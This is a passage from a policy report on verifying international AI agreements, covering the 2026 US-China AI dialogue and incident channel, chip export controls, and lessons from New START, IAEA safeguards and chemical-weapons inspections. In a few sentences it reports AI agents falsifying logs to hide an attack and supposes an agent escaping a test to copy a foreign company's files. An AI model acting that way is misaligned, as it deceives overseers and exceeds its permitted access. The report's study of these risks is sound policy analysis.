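The American, Chinese, British, Japanese and South Korean standards bodies all take part in JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, as do those of many EU states. Of the likely hosts, it is the only one where American and Chinese experts routinely write technical text together. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can be certified under it without anyone measuring what its models can do. The committee could write common terms and a protocol, though ISO standards often take about three years. It has no power to assess institutes or make a state accept a result. In IT security, too, ISO and IEC publish the criteria, while the CCRA handles recognition separately.

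The Network's members have tested models together and know how results can go wrong. Belfield wanted to build his international agency from the Network, starting with evaluations and adding safeguards and monitoring later. But China is not a member and is unlikely to become one.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Any agreement made there would have wide legitimacy, but a two-day meeting is too short to settle details such as token limits, and the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. In Shanghai the same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. As an intergovernmental organisation, it can hire staff and run tests, which the Dialogue can't. But the US government would probably not trust its results, however good the work, because China created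 it.

Countries find it easier to join such forums than to accept the results they produce, judging by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's figures. Of the 24 countries they assessed, 14 had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had such arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Even that figure probably overstates acceptance of foreign tests, because the indicator also includes rulings on foreign providers and general accreditation agreements, which cover far more than AI. A country could therefore score well without ever having accepted a foreign test of a frontier model.

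The most practical arrangement would probably copy the division of labour in IT security, with SC 42 writing the terms and a few willing institutes running the comparisons. Singapore would be a natural host because it issues Common Criteria certificates, belongs to the OECD's chemical data system and ran models in all three of the Network's exercises. A Chinese institute could join a first round without new legal powers if the round used open-weight reference models. To report on unreleased Chinese models, it would need access that China's research institutes cannot currently demand from companies.

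## The US-China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

A Chinese institute could join shared tests only if Beijing approved and Washington accepted it as a partner. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides announced no agreement.

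In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to verify it. The Geneva talks lapsed after Trump took office, and the State Department envoy's post disappeared. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing choices.

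### Trade officials take over

When the idea of talks returned in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, the governments were considering talks on unexpected model behaviour, autonomous military systems and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. After the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* adds that Bessent expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminals. The governments would probably handle export controls on chips separately to keep the safety talks moving.

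The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

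Bessent and He are senior enough to take a problem straight to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva may not have been. But neither runs a body that tests models, and the American one, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department. The arrangement also ties AI safety to trade. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, Bessent and He would have to keep the AI talks going despite having quarrelled over tariffs.

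### The texts of 25 and 26 September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list appeared that night in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

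| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
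| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
| Military crisis communication | No mention | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum as soon as possible |
| Model tests or inspection | No mention | No mention |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so negotiators had probably settled them in advance. The governments could meet every commitment in them by holding one more meeting and exchanging contact details. The sentences do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or give a date for opening the channel.

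The texts differ most over what to call the technology. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the American list, includes the claim that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump uses the term for AI in general, not just for systems that surpass humans. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in an agreement on alerts, because a Chinese official who took "super intelligence" literally might think that an accident with an ordinary customer-service agent did not require an alert.

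The military memorandum, which the American list omits, could also matter for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI system caused an accident at sea, officers would presumably use that line rather than Bessent's, but the published texts don't connect the two. Trump also called for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China, according to the American list, but neither government linked that proposal to AI.

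### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent went beyond the September texts in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident.

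Testing before release is a promising subject, because each government knows least about the other's models at that stage. But an exchange of best practices would cover methods, which are largely public already. Chinese officials could explain the national standard with its bank of 2,000 questions, and American officials could explain how CAISI calculates a model's lag in months, without either side disclosing test results for any unreleased model. Bessent was also describing what he expected, not what China had promised, and he warned in the same speech against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

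It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farm exports. That left little time to discuss model testing in detail.

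Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding on military decisions appears in no written statement. It comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it. The first requires humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second says no "major military operation" may start without human involvement. A drone that picked its own target mid-battle would break the first rule but might comply with the second.

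The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour and has little control over the outcome. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but it is easier to hold the governments to it because both put it in writing. Neither promise would be easy to inspect, because a state can show visitors a procedure that requires a human signature and then abandon it when a war starts.

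BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but this claim is doubtful. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump and Xi did not go into what super intelligence means, so they are less likely to have settled safeguards for it. Trump was also arguing against global rules in Shenzhen on the same day. Until one of the governments publishes the guardrails, there is nothing for the other to comply with or for an inspector to check.

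The leaders expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The meeting has no published AI agenda. They could use it to put the military understanding in writing, which would at least show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's version.

### The chip controls of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, one of Nvidia's second-tier products, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese customers were ordering few H200s while they built up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

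The controls and the dialogue affect each other, although Washington treats them as separate subjects. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American safety proposals were meant to slow China down, and they would be particularly wary of any proposal to count chips. A full Chinese declaration would show how well the export controls were working and might reveal chips that had reached China illegally, so Washington could use it to tighten the controls.

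The restriction on renting may also make China's computing work harder to observe. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre leaves records with a foreign operator, and Washington may be able to persuade that operator to share them. If the company moves the work to Chinese chips at home, Washington loses that possible source of information. The controls probably reduce how much training Chinese companies can do, so the United States may still judge the loss worthwhile.

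The United States could instead offer China chips in return for oversight, as Belfield proposes for countries with a certified regime. It has shown no sign of doing so, and it is doubtful that Beijing would accept, since Chinese companies have ordered few H200s even with no inspection attached.

### What a working channel needs

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Seven weeks after the announcement, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

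Governments cannot share information about incidents that companies have not reported to them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only states such as California and New York require such reports, and the state officials who receive them do not take part in the dialogue. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules might not cover an AI agent that deceived its operators without breaking into anything.

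Developers may also miss an incident. VOA points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The governments must then agree on which incidents justify an alert, and the suggestions so far differ widely. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In earlier talks, the two governments discussed notifying each other of incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

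Suppose an American agent escapes from a test, enters the servers of a Chinese shipping company and copies some files without damaging anything. Washington would have to report this under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Whether it counted as a national security matter would depend on what the company ships, which American officials might not know. A threshold based on harm also means that the warning comes only after the harm has occurred, such as a hospital closing. But if governments reported every intrusion, important alerts could get lost among trivial ones.

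One way to manage this is to send different incidents to different people. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could deal with the shipping company. Triolo suggests these staff could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, but China has no single equivalent, so several Chinese agencies would have to agree on who answers. In winter, Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so at least one side would also need people on duty at night.

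The staff would need rules on what they may do with an alert. A useful message about the shipping company would have to explain how the agent got in and how to stop it. Chinese intelligence would learn from the same explanation how capable the American model is, and about a security flaw that other companies probably share. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful when tensions are high, but that it will last only if sensitive information is well protected. The governments could promise to use alerts only for defence, but neither could check whether the other kept the promise.

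The recipient also could not easily check whether the alert was true. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is the best argument for the channel. But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same explanation. To tell the difference, Chinese officials would want the agent's instructions, its logs and perhaps a conversation with the people who ran the test, but they have no right to any of these under the September texts.

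Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Reuters before the summit that sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start, ThePrint reported. Joint monitoring would go well beyond what the governments agreed to, because each would see some of the evidence before the other had decided what to tell it.

### What the two governments want

Trump has consistently opposed new restrictions. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he rejected "globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. The incident channel fits this position because it places no limit on American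 companies.

A serious argument supports Trump's view. If both countries agreed to slow down or hold back dangerous models, American companies would face scrutiny from the press, the courts and their own employees, while a Chinese violation might go unnoticed for years. An American president would then have given up part of the country's lead for nothing. But this argument applies only to rules that nobody can check, so inspection would answer much of it, although Trump has shown no interest in admitting foreign inspectors.

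Xi has been more supportive of cooperation in public. He said in Washington that AI development must always remain under human control, and in Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that China has raised concerns about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. These concerns are understandable, since Chinese testers cannot examine the strongest American models without permission. But Beijing has not publicly offered to open its own developers to foreign inspectors, so its support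 for coordination has required little of it so far.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can achieve. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reason to keep racing. He still thinks talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly considers a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal.

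McGuire is probably right about the next few months. His argument is less convincing as a case for a permanent limit, because states can cooperate on a danger while they compete over everything else. Brookings' unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security have continued through periods of high tension. Its *From Geneva* (2026) describes them as sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Governments may find cooperation harder, because the participants in those talks do not have to disclose a company's secrets or defend a concession to voters.

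Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the United States and China develop shared terms for AI risks without sharing model weights. This would suit both governments, because American companies could keep their weights secret and officials who received an alert about "loss of control" would know what the sender meant. Shared terms would also supply some of the vocabulary that a common test needs, but they would not provide evidence of what happens in either country's laboratories.

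Scientists from both countries have gone further in joint statements issued since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to fund research into verification methods that protect secrets. Governments would first use these methods to check developers' test results and safeguards, and might later use them to check other states' claims, including declarations of large training runs. The Venice statement mentions independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips as possible methods. A July 2025 statement from Shanghai called for red lines that states can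 verify.

The IDAIS statements are good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what states should check, but weaker evidence that inspection is near. The signatories do not speak for their governments, and they asked for research because many of the methods were not ready.

### How far this is from inspection

Once the incident channel opens, Beijing could use it to ask Washington about an accident it suspected an American developer of concealing. Washington would not have to reply, and if it wanted to, it would depend on what the developer chose to disclose. If Washington asked about a Chinese developer, the Chinese government could almost certainly get the facts from the company, but it could decide how much to share.

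The two governments would need to agree on a rule to inspect against, a list of sites, a right of entry, and limits on what inspectors may see and take away before either side could send inspectors. They have publicly agreed on none of these. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but began inspecting each other's missile bases only in 1988, after signing a treaty that specified which missiles to destroy.

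If the exchange on testing that Bessent expects goes well, American and Chinese institutes could follow it with a first comparison of scores on open-weight reference models. The comparison would require no treaty and no access to either country's developers.

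## How arms-control inspections work

American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's nuclear bases for almost nine years. International inspectors check nuclear plants in Japan and chemical factories in China. The states that designed these inspections had to decide how large a violation inspectors should catch, how soon, and with what probability, and no government has yet made those decisions for AI.

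### Eighteen inspections a year

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Verification began with a database in which each side declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had and where it kept them. Each side updated its data every six months. According to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, each side had to notify the other of most changes between updates within five days. It also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch by satellite. The two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year.

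Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied it with its own technology, could never change it, and repeated it on the missile's canister. Inspectors could read it from a place their escort chose. If a missile's identifier was not in the database, the host had to explain why.

Each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other places, such as storage and repair sites. The visitors gave at least 32 hours' notice but did not say where they would go. Up to ten inspectors flew to one of two agreed airports, and their leader named the site within four hours of landing. The host then had one hour to stop moving missiles, and anything large enough to contain one, out of the base. It had to get the team there within 24 hours after the leader named the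 site.

At a missile base, the escort told the team how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the team leader picked one missile to check. The host could hide the warheads under covers that the inspectors had examined beforehand. The team then counted the covered shapes to check the number without seeing what the warheads looked like. The inspectors could not use cameras themselves, and could talk to the base's staff only through the escort. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were there, the team could choose another site or leave without using up one of its inspections.

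Counting the warheads on one missile at a time can still deter cheating. If Russia had secretly added a warhead to one missile in ten, a single random count would have had a 10% chance of finding an altered missile. A year's ten counts would have had a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, and two years' counts about 88%. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the negotiations, made the same general argument to the Senate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes him as saying that each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies.

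The inspections covered only declared sites. Russia had 35 of these, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The United States relied on satellites and other intelligence to find any missiles hidden elsewhere.

### How the inspections stopped

Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in the second half of 2022, Russia refused, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Russia claimed that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The State Department denied this, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found no public evidence that any inspector had been turned away.

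In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The formal notice covered the data exchanges as well as the inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Putin blamed American support for Ukraine and complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them.

Russia promised to stay within the limits, but the United States became less sure that it had. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites are little help here because they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As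 U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never replied. Washington wants any future agreement to include China, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*.

An AI agreement could end the same way, and its inspectors' findings would be less useful afterwards. A count at a missile base stays informative for months because the base changes slowly, whereas a data centre can switch to a different workload the day after inspectors leave.

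### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, to check that they are not diverting material from civilian plants. Its basic method is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and measures its whole stock about once a year. The inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and calculate the material unaccounted for:

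opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. Measurements are never perfect, so the agency needs a threshold for how large a loss matters. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb after allowing for waste in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

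The agency bases its deadline for detecting a loss on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium could be ready within weeks, so the traditional goal is to detect a loss within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which needs chemical processing first, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

Inspectors must check more items if they want a higher probability of detection. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, so a thief would have to empty ten of them to get 8 kg. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the theft, they need to open about N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>) containers, where N is the number of containers in the store and d is the number emptied. They must open 206 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one, but only 67 for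 a 50% chance.

This works well for sealed containers, but less well at a large plant where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements have an error of 1%, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the inspectors would need to reduce that error to about 2.4 kg. The agency therefore adds cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

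The system's worst failure was to miss undeclared work, and measurement error played no part in it. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors and found the fuel where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in buildings it had not declared, some of them on a site the inspectors regularly visited. It came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War.

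The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuges, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone. But the protocol is optional, and a state with an undeclared programme has an obvious reason not to sign.

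### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for inspecting AI companies because private firms own most of the plants it covers. The same chemicals can go into pesticides, plastics or weapons. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so each state needs a domestic law that requires its companies to file declarations and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

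The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous but have some commercial uses. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, which can last up to four days. A Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than a day. In both cases, inspectors compare the company's declarations with its equipment and records, and can take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

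Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host receives at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The host cannot refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let the inspectors inside the perimeter, and it can negotiate over what they see there.

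The rules for these negotiations are called managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, which keeps a company's other formulas secret. It can also let the inspectors pick a limited number of rooms at random instead of searching all of them. If it closes off an area, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is hiding nothing illegal there.

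No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the United States publicly accused Russia and Syria of violations during that time. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating. But a state that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. A similar right in an AI agreement could easily go unused too. American law also allows the president to refuse an inspection under the convention if it may threaten national security, so domestic law can create a right of refusal even when a treaty has none.

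| | New START | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors should catch | False counts of missiles, bombers or warheads | Loss of one significant quantity; undeclared nuclear work | Banned chemicals or false declarations |
| How soon | No deadline; up to 18 inspections a year | One month to one year, depending on the material | No deadline; depends on the plant's schedule |
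| Probability | Not fixed; rises with each inspection | A target that determines the sample | Not fixed |
| Who inspects | Citizens of the other state | Staff of an international body | Staff of an international body |
| How hosts protect secrets | Covers, escorts and a ban on inspectors' cameras | Confidentiality rules and managed access | Confidentiality rules and managed access |

### Why states refuse inspections

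Most arms races have run without inspections, even though an honest state should welcome the chance to prove its honesty. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that enough transparency to reassure one side can leave the other unsafe. For example, a visit that proves a base contains no forbidden weapons may also show inspectors how to attack it.

They set this out in a model with one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. If the small discount on future payoffs is left out, the first state keeps a deal when

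[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, which can reward compliance and is lost to a cheater once it is exposed. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. With S = 15, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, monitoring must catch at least 50% of efforts. If λ alone rises to 0.3, it must catch about 90%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

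Closer monitoring also gives the inspecting state more information it could use in a war or an arms race. Above some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal, and the host knows this. A deal is therefore possible only if cheating can be deterred with less openness than that. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

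Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how few weapons it had in store, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

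Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime are strong evidence that he resisted partly for his own safety.

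Other scholars have seen domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks object because governments cannot accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. Their argument is probably right about many failed negotiations, but it explains the end of New START less well. The rules had protected both sides' secrets well enough for almost a decade, and they had not changed when Russia refused to resume inspections. But the war in Ukraine had made the same visits look more dangerous to Moscow and given it a reason to punish Washington.

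### Covers, sensors and outside inspectors

States can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy by redesigning the inspection. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides knew that the narrower inspections would miss some violations, but thought they would catch enough.

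Managed access works similarly. The inspectors get an answer to one question, and the host hides as much as possible of everything else. It is most useful when the answer is simple, such as the number of covered shapes on a missile or whether a sample contains a nerve agent.

The two sides can also give the job to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman say this removes the conflict in principle. It works only if each side trusts the inspectors to report violations and to keep its secrets from its rival. After what the CIA reportedly did in Iraq, a host has good reason to doubt that inspectors will keep its secrets. An international agency for AI would also struggle, as the European Commission may, to find qualified people with no ties to developers.

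### What carries over to AI

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles. They are physical objects that can carry unique identifiers, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that the nuclear-related goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. New START's database, notices of shipment and random checks could be adapted to chips, and counting chips reveals little about what a company has trained.

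The rest of the procedure fits AI less well. New START's inspectors could look only into containers and buildings large enough to hold a missile or other treaty item. A model's weights can fit on a portable drive, and no host would let inspectors search every bag and drawer. A developer could also send the weights to another site over a cable or continue the work there, so stopping the lorries at the gate would not help. To preserve the evidence, an agreement would have to require the host to freeze logs and network connections within minutes of the inspectors naming a site.

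IAEA accounting can detect theft because plutonium taken from a store is missing from it. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect the theft. Inspectors could instead account for computing capacity, by subtracting declared work and idle time from what the chips could have done. As at a large plutonium plant, though, a small percentage error would be a large absolute amount. A million heavily used H100s can do about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in a year, so a 1% error would be 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to hide a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

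The timeliness goal is easier to translate. A run of that size would take 10,000 hidden chips most of a year, but 100,000 could finish it in 29 days. An annual inspection might catch the slower run in progress but would probably miss the faster one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for warning before a state has gained any meaningful advantage, so the interval between inspections would have to be shorter than the fastest run the hidden chips could complete. The dangerous amount of computation would also change over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1980, but if better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability, the AI equivalent of a significant quantity would have to halve too. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for agreements based on chips.

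Inspectors under the chemical convention work in an industry with both civilian and military uses, but they can test a sample for a banned substance. No equivalent test exists for chips, because the same chips train models and serve customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* concludes that data-centre inspections would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorised training. Managed access also lets the host log off its computers, which are what inspectors need to examine in a data centre. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify what the host must leave running, and perhaps provide ways to check the computation without exposing confidential information.

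States could avoid some of this by restricting civilian uses as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers might have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but the civilian economy would have lost the use of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to curb military competition without limiting valuable civilian technology. A ceiling on all large data centres would be easier to inspect than a rule about what each may train, but it would also limit hospitals, banks and other users of AI.

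Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspections of AI work would have to be especially intrusive, because the restricted activity is easy to disguise. They would also be especially risky for the host, because the same data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and government work. Counting chips from outside the racks would be much less intrusive and risky. An agreement limited to such counts would therefore be easier to reach, but inspectors would not check what the chips were running.

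### When one side has more to lose

New START gave the United States and Russia equal inspection quotas for broadly similar arsenals. In an online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and find that the main results still hold. But two states with equal inspection rights may learn very different amounts.

If American companies have the better methods, a Chinese inspector in San Francisco could learn more about how to build a frontier model than an American inspector in Hangzhou. The American might learn more about Chinese government and industry, because less is public about them. During the Cold War, the United States favoured inspections because it believed its openness already put it at a disadvantage, while the Soviet Union resisted them. The United States may be less eager for AI inspections because it also has valuable commercial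 secrets to protect.

A weaker state might want to hide how weak it is, as Britain did in the 1930s. If China is short of chips, it might refuse a count that seems harmless to the United States, both to hide the size of the shortage and because it suspects that Washington would use the figures to tighten export controls.

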